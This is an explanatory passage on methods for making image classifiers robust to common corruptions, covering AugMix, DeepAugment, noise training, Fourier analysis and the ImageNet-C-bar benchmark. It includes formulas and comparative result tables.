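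$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_j\,\|\,M),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)=\sum_k p(k)\ln\frac{p(k)}{M(k)}.$$

A network with only two classes, bus and tram, might give a bus a probability of 0.9 in the original photograph and 0.6 in each of two blends. The average is 0.7 for bus and 0.3 for tram. The KL terms are about 0.116 for the original and 0.023 for each blend, and the divergence is their mean, about 0.054. The divergence would be zero if the network gave all three versions the same probabilities. It can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.1, so a single badly distorted image can't dominate the training.

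Only the first term, which covers the original photograph, uses the correct label *y*. For the blended images, the network is trained to make the same prediction as for the original, whether or not that prediction is correct. Adversarial logit pairing used a similar penalty, but with images deliberately altered to fool the network instead of random blends.

### Which operations were left out

AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that automatically searches for good combinations of alterations. Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, because these five might overlap with ImageNet-C. They added no noise or blur, and described the remaining operations and the corruptions as "disjoint".

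None of AugMix's remaining operations shares a name with an ImageNet-C corruption, but some can produce similar images. Mintun and colleagues trained several networks on small images, each with a single type of operation and AugMix-style blending, and tested them on motion blur. The networks trained with geometric operations did much better than an ordinary one, while those trained with colour operations did not. Blending shifted copies of a picture produces something close to motion blur, even though AugMix has no blur operation. They also found that solarising resembles impulse noise, since both insert bright pixels. Equalising and autocontrast still change the contrast, although the operation called "contrast" was removed.

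The results on ImageNet-C fit this concern. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's corruption error most on contrast (21 points), motion blur (18) and impulse noise (15). But it also lowered the error by 14 points each on Gaussian and shot noise, and by at least 7 on every corruption type, so similarity to a few corruptions can't easily explain the whole improvement. Mintun and colleagues did later find that methods of this kind lose much of their advantage on corruptions unlike the alterations used in training.

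### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and colleagues compared AugMix with other methods on a ResNet-50. One of these, Patch Uniform, adds noise to randomly chosen regions of the image. Another applies random chains of the operations used in AugMix, but without blending or the consistency loss. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Clean error | mCE | mFR |
|---|---|---|---|
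| Standard | 23.9 | 80.6 | 57.2 |
| Random chains | 23.6 | 76.1 | 52.2 |
| Patch Uniform | 24.5 | 74.3 | 45.3 |
| SIN and photographs | 27.2 | 73.3 | 55.0 |
| AutoAugment without the overlapping operations | 22.8 | 72.7 | 51.7 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 | 37.4 |
| AugMix and SIN | 25.2 | 64.9 | 38.9 |

AugMix had the lowest clean error and the lowest mCE of any single method, so it improved robustness without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs. Adding SIN lowered the mCE further, to 64.9%, but raised the clean error by almost three points. (The paper's text gives 64.1%, but the fifteen corruption errors in its table average 64.9%.) Some of AugMix's gain may come from longer training, since its network trained for 180 epochs instead of the usual 90 for a ResNet-50.

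Overlap may also explain part of the fall in mFR from 57.2% to 37.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations that resemble ImageNet-C corruptions, but kept rotation and shifting, which are also ImageNet-P perturbations. AugMix cut the flip rate for shifts from 43% to 25%. But the largest falls were on motion blur, from 62% to 30%, and snow, from 66% to 38%, and snow resembles none of the nine operations. The consistency loss probably helps, because it rewards the kind of stability that ImageNet-P measures.

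To find out which part of AugMix matters, Hendrycks and colleagues switched off different parts of it when training a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more feature maps per layer. With standard training, the network's error on CIFAR-10-C was 26.9%. The table gives its errors after training with random chains of operations.

| | Without consistency loss | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chains applied directly | 17.0 | 14.7 |
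| Chains blended as in AugMix | 13.1 | 11.2 |

The chains alone account for almost 10 of the nearly 16 points gained. Blending adds another 3.5 to 4 points and the consistency loss adds about 2, and each helps with or without the other.

These proportions don't hold for full-size images, which fits Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2018 warning about small images. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mCE by 12.2 points, and the random chains accounted for only 4.5 of them. Blending, the consistency loss and possibly the training time accounted for the rest.

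### Two scores for the same baseline

The standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% in the SIN paper and 80.6% in the AugMix paper. Its clean error, measured on ordinary photographs, is 23.9% in both, so that figure alone would not show that the networks differ.

The gap comes mostly from a few corruption types. The two networks differ by at most two points on the three noises, zoom blur and pixelation. On fog, the corruption error is 66% for one and 75% for the other, and the difference is 7 or 8 points on snow, brightness, contrast and defocus blur. The cause isn't clear. *The Many Faces of Robustness*, a later paper by several of the AugMix researchers, also reports 80.6% for a ResNet-50 and mentions only that it came from a different codebase.

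A four-point difference is enough to mislead readers who compare results across the two papers. The best SIN result from one paper (69.3%) looks almost equal to the AugMix result from the other (68.4%), but the gap between the two methods within the AugMix paper is 4.9 points.

The results agree more closely when each method is compared with the baseline from its own paper. SIN lowered the mCE by 7.4 points in one paper and 7.3 in the other, although the absolute scores were four points apart. The match may be partly coincidence, because the AugMix researchers repainted the images less strongly and trained their network from scratch. Even so, an mCE can be safely compared only with others from the same paper.

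### DeepAugment

SIN and AugMix both depend on alterations that people designed or chose. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which distorts an image by damaging a neural network while the network processes it.

DeepAugment starts with an image-to-image network, which takes a picture and returns a picture. Hendrycks and colleagues used two: one that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and one that increases an image's resolution. Normally, each returns a picture very close to its input. On every pass, DeepAugment chooses layers at random and sets some of the network's weights or intermediate values there to zero, reverses their signs, smooths them or rearranges them. The resulting picture usually still shows the same object, but with odd colours, smears or patterns that would be hard to design by hand. Each network produces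 one distorted copy of the training set, and the classifier trains on both copies together with the clean photographs.

DeepAugment lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 60.4%, and to 53.6% when combined with AugMix. The combination did better than a network pretrained on a thousand times as many labelled images. The choice of image-to-image network seems not to matter much, since Hendrycks and colleagues found that even untrained networks with random weights produce useful distortions.

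"The Many Faces of Robustness" describes DeepAugment's distortions as disjoint from the ImageNet-C corruptions, but this is harder to check than for AugMix. AugMix has nine operations, and a reader can compare each with the fifteen corruption types. DeepAugment has no such list, because the effect of reversing a sign in a middle layer depends on the network, the layer and the picture. A compression network altered this way could plausibly sometimes produce something like blur or JPEG damage.

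Hendrycks and colleagues also tested these methods on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The error was 63.9% for a standard ResNet-50, 58.5% with style transfer, 58.9% with AugMix and 57.8% with DeepAugment. They took this as evidence that texture bias harms robustness, because the renditions have unusual textures and training on varied images helped. But AugMix keeps much of a photograph's original texture and still did about as well as style transfer, so the results fit at least as well with the explanation that more varied training images improve robustness.

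## Training on noise, and an explanation by frequency, 2019 to 2021

AugMix excluded noise from its training augmentations because ImageNet-C tests for it. Other researchers trained directly on Gaussian noise, one of the benchmark's fifteen corruption types. The benchmark's rules discourage this but allow it if researchers disclose it. Training on noise lowered the mCE a great deal, but researchers disagreed about whether it makes a network more robust in general or mainly to noise.

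### Gaussian noise training

Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on batches that were half clean and half noisy. For the noisy half, the program added Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ and clipped the result to the range from 0 to 1. If *L* is the usual penalty for a wrong answer and θ stands for the network's parameters, the training on these images minimises

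$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

They tuned σ, choosing from nine values "inspired by" the noise in ImageNet-C. A σ of 0.5, or 50% of the brightness range, worked best. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise reaches only 38%, at severity 5.

Keeping half of each batch clean matters because a network trained only on noisy images can overfit to the strength of the noise. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained a network on small CIFAR-10 images, all with noise of σ = 0.05. Its loss was lowest at almost exactly that strength and rose for both weaker and stronger noise. This happens because the noise added to an image with *d* colour values nearly always has a length close to σ√*d*, which is about 2.8 for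 these images. Without clean images in the batch, the network trains only on images about that far from a clean photograph.

Keeping half of each batch clean raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, and clean accuracy rose slightly too. The half-clean network in the comparison of losses was also trained with noise twice as strong, so the clean images may not explain the whole improvement.

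### Learning the most confusing noise

Gaussian noise is only one kind of noise, and not the most harmful kind. Rusak and colleagues therefore trained a second, very small network, the generator, to produce noise that confuses the classifier as much as possible. They called the method adversarial noise training. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}_\epsilon(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\epsilon,$$

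where φ stands for the generator's parameters and *p*_φ for the distribution of noise it produces. The program alternates between two kinds of step. It adjusts φ to increase the classifier's loss, then adjusts θ to reduce it. The constraint fixes the total size of the noise at ε, since the generator could otherwise win by drowning the picture.

The generator has about a thousand parameters. It takes random numbers and transforms each pixel's numbers separately, so it can't produce a spatial pattern or adapt the noise to the photograph. It can only change how often small and large values occur. This method is much weaker than an ordinary adversarial attack, which computes a separate δ for each image. Even so, the learned noise made an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify images at a median size of 16, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise.

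A classifier that trains against one generator tends to lose its robustness to noise from earlier ones. Rusak and colleagues therefore filled each batch with 50% clean images, 30% images with noise from the current generator and 20% with noise from earlier versions. They also regularly replaced the generator with a new one trained from scratch. Without the earlier versions, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 51.1% to 48.9%. In another version of the method, the generator could coordinate the noise within 3-by-3 blocks of pixels, which produces small specks a little like snow.

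The table gives results, in per cent, for ResNet-50 on the released ImageNet-C files. The noise average is calculated from the published accuracy on each noise type.

| Training method | mCE | Accuracy on the 3 noise types | Accuracy on the other 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77 | 27 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise at ImageNet-C's five strengths | 65 | 65 | 45.2 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 64 | 58 | 47.1 |
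| Adversarial noise | 62 | 65 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial noise in 3-by-3 blocks | 63 | 64 | 47.0 |
| Adversarial noise in 3-by-3 blocks, and SIN | 61 | 61 | 50.6 |
| AugMix | 65 | 40 | 50.4 |

(The AugMix paper gives an mCE of 68.4%, but Rusak and colleagues tested the publicly released network, which scores better.)

Adversarial noise training has a lower mCE than AugMix, but AugMix is almost three points more accurate on the twelve corruption types that are not noise. Someone using mCE to choose a classifier for foggy or blurred photographs would therefore choose the wrong network.

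### Patch Gaussian

Noise training can also reduce accuracy on clean images, since noise hides fine detail that a network could use. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, tried to avoid this by adding noise to only one square of each image. The program picks a random centre, a side length of up to 250 pixels and a noise strength of up to 100% of the brightness range. The rest of the image stays clean, which preserves some fine detail. Very strong noise wipes out the square, much as Cutout does, and a very large square amounts to ordinary noise training.

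They chose these settings without using ImageNet-C, by picking the network most robust to Gaussian noise at six strengths among those that met a minimum clean accuracy. They wrote that this ensured their selection "does not overfit" to the benchmark. But the benchmark includes Gaussian noise and the closely related shot and impulse noise, so the procedure selects directly for these three types, though it avoids fitting to the other twelve.

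The table gives their results for ResNet-50, in per cent. The last column averages the corruption errors without the noise types.

| Training method | Clean error | mCE | Mean corruption error without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.6 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| Gaussian noise on the whole image | 24.4 | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 24.0 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Patch Gaussian, lower minimum for clean accuracy | 24.4 | 69.3 | 71.8 |
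| SIN and photographs | 25.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

The last two networks have the same mCE, but the one trained with SIN is better on the types that are not noise. Lopes and colleagues acknowledged that their gains were "more concentrated" in noise. The concentration is more extreme on corruptions generated in memory, without JPEG compression, where Patch Gaussian cut the error by 42% on the three noise types and by only 3% on the nine others they tested. It helped a larger network, ResNet-200, more, lowering the mCE by 7.1 points and the average without noise by 5.2.

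Mintun and colleagues compared image alterations in a feature space where Patch Gaussian also lies close to the noise corruptions. They found that augmentation methods did markedly worse on dissimilar corruptions.

### Robust in general, or robust to noise?

An argument against noise training as a general remedy is that most of its benefit comes from the three noise types among the fifteen corruptions. When models are trained on noise with σ = 0.5, those three types account for more than 60% of the improvement in average accuracy. Rusak and colleagues also compared noise strengths by the trained models' accuracy on ImageNet-C itself, although the benchmark has four extra corruption types for tuning.

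They acknowledged the first problem, putting the scores of most of their noise-trained networks in brackets and writing that these methods overfit to the noise types. But they pointed out that accuracy on the other twelve types had also risen, by 4.8 points with Gaussian noise and 5.4 with adversarial noise. Tuning is unlikely to explain all of this gain, because they adjusted only one number. Training on speckle noise, which is not among the fifteen types, also raised accuracy on the other twelve, though only by about two points.

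Training on Gaussian noise also helped with other corruptions, but unevenly. Performance improved by 8 to 11 points on frosted glass blur, pixelation, JPEG compression and defocus blur, did not improve on brightness and contrast, and fell by about two points on fog. Matching the benchmark's noise more closely made the imbalance worse. The network trained at ImageNet-C's five noise strengths did 7 points better on noise than the one trained at σ = 0.5 and 2 points worse on the other corruptions, yet their mCEs were almost equal.

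Rusak and colleagues did not bracket the scores of the network trained on adversarial noise in 3-by-3 blocks, arguing that this noise differed enough from the benchmark's to avoid overfitting. The results don't support that distinction, because the network scored almost the same as the other one trained on adversarial noise on the benchmark's noise types, and slightly worse on the other corruption types.

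Rusak and colleagues also had to explain why noise training had failed in earlier work. Geirhos and colleagues had found in 2018 that training on one type of noise didn't even help with another. Rusak and colleagues replied that those experiments used "vastly higher" noise levels. Their results make this explanation plausible for noise, since training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise from 24% to 57%. But they didn't repeat the 2018 experiments with weaker noise. They also fine-tuned a trained network instead of starting from scratch, and kept half of each batch clean, so noise strength is only one possible reason for the different outcome.

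Rusak and colleagues' comparison with Ford and colleagues is better controlled, because both groups tested an Inception v3 on the released files. Ford and colleagues trained from scratch and added noise of varying strength to every image. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned the model, left half of each batch clean, and gave the other half noise with a fixed σ of 0.4, the maximum in the earlier study. Averages calculated from the published results show where the new procedure helped.

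| Gain in accuracy from noise training (points) | 3 noise types | Other 12 types |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Rusak and colleagues | 19.7 | 4.9 |

Most of the difference is on the noise types. The earlier network handled raw noise well but lost that ability when the files were compressed, and the new procedure largely prevented this loss. Outside the noise types, careful tuning gained less than one point over the older method.

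### Low and high frequencies

Training on noise helps with blur and JPEG compression but not with fog. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) tried to explain this difference by the frequencies that each corruption changes.

The Fourier transform rewrites any image as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own direction, spacing and strength. Low frequencies are broad waves, with perhaps one light and one dark band across the whole picture, that carry the overall layout of light and shade. High frequencies are fine stripes only a few pixels wide that carry sharp edges, fur and grain.

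Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly, so it overwhelms the faint high frequencies and barely disturbs the strong low ones. Blur removes high frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low ones. To put a number on this, Yin and colleagues subtracted the clean image *X* from its corrupted version *C*(*X*), applied a filter *H* that keeps only high frequencies, and calculated

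$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2},$$

the share of the change that lies in the high frequencies.

Ordinary networks depend heavily on fine detail. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested a network on ImageNet images containing only high frequencies, it reached about 50% accuracy, although people could hardly see anything in them. They proposed that training on noise teaches a network to ignore this fragile detail and rely on coarse content. This would make the network more robust to corruptions that damage detail but less robust to those that alter coarse content.

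### How a Fourier heat map works

To see which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to the test images:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

*U*ᵢⱼ is a single wave pattern scaled to length 1, and *i* and *j* determine its direction and spacing. The number *v* sets its strength, and *r* is randomly +1 or −1, so the wave is as likely to brighten a given spot as to darken it. The program adds each wave in turn to every test image, measures the network's error, and colours the point (*i*, *j*) accordingly. The centre of the finished map shows the error for the broadest waves, and the edges show it for the finest.

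The map of an ordinary network has low error only in a small area around the centre. Noise training greatly lowers the error further out but slightly shrinks the low-error area at the centre. Lopes and colleagues made similar maps for Patch Gaussian and found that it also reduces sensitivity to high-frequency waves. Unlike a network trained on whole-image noise, a Patch Gaussian network could still classify images that contained only high frequencies.

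### The trade-off in numbers

Yin and colleagues tested ResNet-50s on twelve ImageNet-C corruption types, with the corruptions generated in memory. Besides noise training, they tried AutoAugment without its brightness and contrast operations, and two filters applied to every image in both training and testing, one to remove fine detail and one to remove the coarsest content. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

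| Test images | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Fine detail removed | Coarsest content removed | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 58.0 |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 | 50.7 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 44.1 | 54.1 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 | 56.6 |
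| Average of the 12 types | 50.9 | 57.4 | 52.4 | 47.9 | 58.8 |

Training on noise raised accuracy by 25 points on Gaussian noise but lowered it by 10 on fog and 9 on contrast. Across the nine types that are not noise, gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and average accuracy rose only from 53.5% to 53.7%. The filters are the best evidence for the frequency explanation, because they directly change which frequencies are available. Removing fine detail helped on noise and blur and hurt on fog and contrast, while removing the coarsest content had the opposite effect.

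Adversarial training can lower accuracy on some corruptions even more. Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with an added denoising layer. Its accuracy was 4.6% on fog and 9.3% on contrast, compared with 49.1% and 42.8% for an ordinary ResNet-152.

Rusak and colleagues' noise training lowered accuracy by only two points on fog and not at all on contrast. The losses may have been small because half of each training batch was clean images, or because the network was tested on the released, compressed files, on which Ford and colleagues' network also lost hardly any accuracy on fog and contrast.

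### Where the explanation fails

Yin and colleagues tested the frequency explanation on CIFAR-10 by training a network with "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. If frequency alone determined robustness, this training should have helped with fog. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the benchmark's fog fell from 96% to 91% at severity 1 and from 74% to 46% at severity 5. They suggested that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the information in a photograph. Another possible reason is that the fog corruption also reduces the photograph's contrast, which added noise does not.

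Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, added a training penalty that makes a network respond mainly to chosen frequencies. They tested ResNet-50s on 25 ImageNet classes at severity 2.

| Accuracy (%) | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 59.2 | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| Trained on Gaussian noise | 38.8 | 35.0 | 27.1 |
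| Made to rely on low frequencies | 71.5 | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| Made to use all frequencies equally | 65.8 | 59.7 | 53.0 |

The network that relied on low frequencies did slightly better on fog and contrast than the ordinary one, so a preference for low frequencies can't be the only reason noise training does badly on those corruptions. Noise training also made performance on defocus blur much worse in these results, although the frequency explanation predicts an improvement. Krishnamachari and colleagues used noise of a single strength, so the overfitting to one noise level that Kireev and colleagues described may be part of the cause.

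### Combining two specialists

If training for high-frequency corruptions lowers accuracy on low-frequency ones, one solution is to train two networks and average their predictions. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) did this in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* with two ResNet-50s, both trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. They fine-tuned one on Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur and the other on changes in contrast.

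The noise and blur specialist also had a smoothness penalty on the feature maps of its first layer. For a map with value $a_{p,q}$ at row *p* and column *q*, the penalty is

$$\sum_{p,q}\Big(\big|a_{p,q}-a_{p+1,q}\big|+\big|a_{p,q}-a_{p,q+1}\big|\Big).$$

It adds up the differences between neighbouring values, so the network learns first-layer filters that don't react to every stray pixel.

Averaging any two networks tends to help, so Saikia and colleagues also tested a pair without specialists. The last five columns give the corruption error for individual types, and all figures are percentages.

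| Networks | Clean error | mCE | Gaussian noise | Contrast | Fog | Motion blur | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 24.2 | 53.6 | 46 | 48 | 54 | 50 | 61 |
| Plain pair | 24.0 | 51.9 | 43 | 46 | 53 | 49 | 61 |
| Pair, one with the smoothness penalty | 23.6 | 49.7 | 41 | 46 | 53 | 47 | 58 |
| Pair of specialists | 22.7 | 47.9 | 36 | 35 | 53 | 56 | 66 |

The specialists lowered the mCE by 4 points compared with the plain pair, and also lowered the clean error. But Gaussian noise and contrast are ImageNet-C corruptions, and Gaussian blur is one of the benchmark's tuning types. The smoothness penalty, which has no such overlap with the benchmark, accounts for about half of the improvement and did not raise the error on any of the five types in the table. The fine-tuning then lowered the error by 11 points on contrast and 5 on Gaussian noise, but raised it by 8 or 9 points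 on motion and zoom blur. Contrast training had also helped with fog in a smaller test with 100 classes, but on the full benchmark both pairs have the same error on fog.

Saikia and colleagues also tested the networks on objects cut out of road photographs taken in severe weather. The average error was 16.2% for the plain pair and 14.5% for the specialists. The specialists had a lower error in sandstorms, which ImageNet-C doesn't include (19.0% against 21.4%). In real snow their error was 10.6%, against 13.5% for the plain pair, although the two pairs had scored the same on ImageNet-C's artificial snow.

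## ImageNet-C-bar: what happened on dissimilar corruptions in 2021

The AugMix researchers removed every operation that they thought might overlap with an ImageNet-C corruption, and Hendrycks and colleagues said that DeepAugment's distortions did not overlap with the benchmark's corruptions. Mintun and colleagues doubted that this precaution was enough. They developed a way to measure how closely a training alteration resembles a test corruption, then built a new test set, ImageNet-C-bar, from ten corruption types unlike the original fifteen. Every augmentation method they tested lost part of its advantage on the new set, from about a third to almost nine tenths.

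Their doubt came from an experiment with motion blur. Training on blended, shifted copies of photographs lowered the error on that corruption, because a moving camera also blends slightly shifted copies of a scene. A rule that bans only the exact test corruptions from training still allows training on similar ones.

A low error on ImageNet-C could therefore mean either that a method makes networks robust in general or that its alterations happen to look like some of the fifteen corruption types. To find out which, Mintun and colleagues needed a way to measure how similar the alterations and corruptions were.

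### Measuring the similarity of two alterations

Mintun and colleagues compared features, the numbers in a network's last hidden layer, rather than pixels, because two copies of a photograph with different random noise look the same to a person but differ at nearly every pixel. They trained this network with standard augmentation only, so that its features would not favour any of the methods under study.

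Let $\hat f(x)$ be the features of image *x*, and let *t* be one specific alteration, such as a rotation by ten degrees. The feature of the alteration is the average change it causes over a fixed set *D* of images:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Averaging the features over many images removes most of what is specific to any one image and leaves the effect of the alteration. Two alterations are similar if their averaged features are close together.

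An augmentation scheme produces many different alterations at random, and so does a corruption such as snow. The obvious way to compare them is to average the features of each and measure the distance between the averages:

$$d_{\text{avg}}=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{a}[f(a)]-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\,\big\|,$$

where *a* is an alteration from the scheme and *c* one from the corruption. Mintun and colleagues showed why this fails by training networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and testing them on impulse noise. If a share *q* of the training images has impulse noise, the average feature of the mixture lies at a distance of (1 − *q*) times the full distance between the two corruptions. The distance therefore grows steadily as the share of noisy images falls. The error on impulse noise did not follow it, staying low until almost none of the training images had that noise.

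Networks can learn from rare examples, so what matters is whether the scheme ever produces something close to the corruption. The minimal sample distance (MSD) measures this. A program draws a large set *A* of random alterations from the scheme and keeps only the closest one:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|\,f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\,\big\|.$$

Suppose impulse noise and motion blur lie 10 units apart, and 5% of the training images have impulse noise while the rest have motion blur. The distance between the training average and the impulse noise average is 9.5, close to the 10 it would be with no impulse noise in training. But about 5,000 of 100,000 sampled alterations are impulse noise, so the MSD is close to zero.

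The distance between averages also penalises varied schemes. A scheme that covers noise, blur and fog has an average far from all three, but its MSD to each can be small.

### 512 augmentation schemes

To test whether MSD predicts error, Mintun and colleagues used every subset of AugMix's nine basic operations as an augmentation scheme, 512 in all. They trained a small Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with each scheme and measured its error on the fifteen corruption types of CIFAR-10-C. They also calculated the MSD from each scheme to each corruption type, using 100 images, 100 samples of the corruption and 100,000 alterations.

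They then compared the two rankings of the schemes, by MSD and by error, for each corruption type. A rank correlation of 1 means that the order is the same, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Mintun and colleagues obtained these values:

| Group | Rank correlation between MSD and error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Impulse 0.90, shot 0.83, Gaussian 0.76 |
| Blur | Motion 0.86, defocus 0.83, zoom 0.77, frosted glass 0.69 |
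| Weather | Fog 0.68, frost 0.66, snow 0.65, brightness 0.27 |
| Digital | Elastic 0.77, contrast 0.66, pixelation 0.35, JPEG 0.33 |

The correlation was above 0.6 for twelve of the fifteen types. The pattern was much the same with features from a VGG-19 instead, though most correlations were slightly lower.

MSD did worst on brightness. Mintun and colleagues suggested that brightness is a single property that varies a lot from image to image, so the features may represent it poorly. The schemes' errors on brightness also differed by only a couple of percentage points, so there was little to predict.

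A scheme with more operations tends to have a lower MSD to every corruption because it produces a wider range of alterations. The correlations could therefore partly reflect a general benefit of variety. But variety alone would not produce the specific effects that individual operations had. Adding solarising to a scheme greatly reduced its MSD to impulse noise and hardly changed its MSD to motion blur, and adding sideways shifts did the reverse.

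The same relationship appeared in published methods. Patch Gaussian had a low MSD to the noise types and also to frosted glass blur, which resembles noise because it swaps neighbouring pixels at random. AutoAugment, which includes contrast changes and blurring, was close to the contrast and defocus blur corruptions. However, its MSD to fog did not predict its error on fog.

### Changing the similarity directly

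Because a correlation between schemes doesn't show that similarity causes the lower error, Mintun and colleagues also varied the similarity while keeping the same nine operations. They drew 100,000 AugMix alterations, sorted them by their distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on fixed subsets without AugMix's consistency loss.

A normal training run would use about 5 million different alterations, but a random subset of around 1,000 did equally well. Training on only the 100 or so closest alterations beat ordinary AugMix by about one percentage point. Training on the most distant ones was about five points worse.

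This is better evidence than the correlations, although the most distant alterations may also be the most extreme, and less useful for that reason. The result also suggests that a scheme loses little by including many alterations irrelevant to a particular corruption, because always using the best alterations, rather than using them occasionally, gained only that one point.

Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) later found similar evidence on full-size images. In *PRIME*, they compared AugMix with their own augmentation method, also called PRIME, on 1,000 ImageNet images. They made 100 altered copies of each image and measured the distance from each of its 75 corrupted versions to the nearest copy. By their measure, the average distance was 0.0175 for AugMix and 0.0077 for PRIME, and PRIME also had the lower error on ImageNet-C. In the examples they inspected, AugMix's copies looked more like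 the blur corruptions than PRIME's did, and AugMix performed better on some of the blurs.

### Choosing ten corruptions out of thirty

If similarity to the benchmark explains much of a method's success, the method should do worse on dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues tested this by building thirty new corruption types from image filters and noise patterns they found online. These included warps, blurs, colour distortions, added noise and patterns that hide part of the picture. They made each type in ten strengths, all mild enough for a person to recognise the image.

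The most unusual corruptions would probably have been the most destructive, since a heavily damaged image differs greatly from all others. A rise in error would then have shown only that the new test was harder. ImageNet-C-bar was therefore chosen only from sets of ten corruption types on which an ordinary network's average error was within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C.

A program sampled 100,000 such sets and calculated how far each lay from ImageNet-C:

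$$d=\mathbb{E}_{c\in\text{new}}\Big[\min_{c'\in\text{ImageNet-C}} d_{\text{avg}}(c,c')\Big].$$

This measure takes the distance from each new corruption *c* to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption *c′* and averages these distances over the set. It uses the distance between averages instead of MSD because it compares two corruptions rather than a varied training scheme and a corruption. Mintun and colleagues repeated the procedure five times and kept the ten types that contributed most to the distance.

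They fixed this procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results, and it used only networks with standard augmentation, so they could not have picked corruptions on which AugMix or Patch Gaussian happened to fail.

The result is ImageNet-C-bar, which they write as a C with a bar over it. Like ImageNet-C, it has five severities for each type:

- **Blue noise sample** scatters dark pixels over the image.
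- **Plasma, Perlin and brown noise** are cloudier random patterns.
- **Single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves** add regular wave patterns.
- **Checkerboard** hides parts of the image.
- **Sparkles and inverse sparkles** add bright or dark bursts.
- **Caustic refraction** distorts the image as rippling water does.

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) classifies six of these types as noise and four as digital. The set has no blur or weather types, so it doesn't test how well a method handles an unfamiliar kind of blur. CIFAR-10-C-bar, the version for small images, uses a partly different list, including circular motion blur and the coloured fringes produced by a poor lens.

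Some later descriptions make the set sound more natural than it is. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes the ten types as coming from a larger set of real-world corruptions, but they include concentric sine waves, which rarely occur in real photographs.

### How much of the gain carried over

Mintun and colleagues tested seven kinds of augmentation on ResNet-50. The errors in the next table are plain averages over all corruption types and severities, in per cent. They are not mCEs, which are normalized by AlexNet's errors. The figures also don't match those from papers that used the released ImageNet-C files, because Mintun and colleagues generated the corruptions in memory, and Ford and colleagues had found that the released files are harder than corruptions generated that way.

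The last column is calculated from the others. The ordinary network has an error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar, so a method with errors *E* and *Ē* on the two sets carries over the share

$$\frac{57.7-\bar E}{58.1-E}$$

of its gain. For AugMix this is (57.7 − 52.4)/(58.1 − 49.2) = 5.3/8.9, or about 60%.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share carried over |
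|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| SIN and photographs | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
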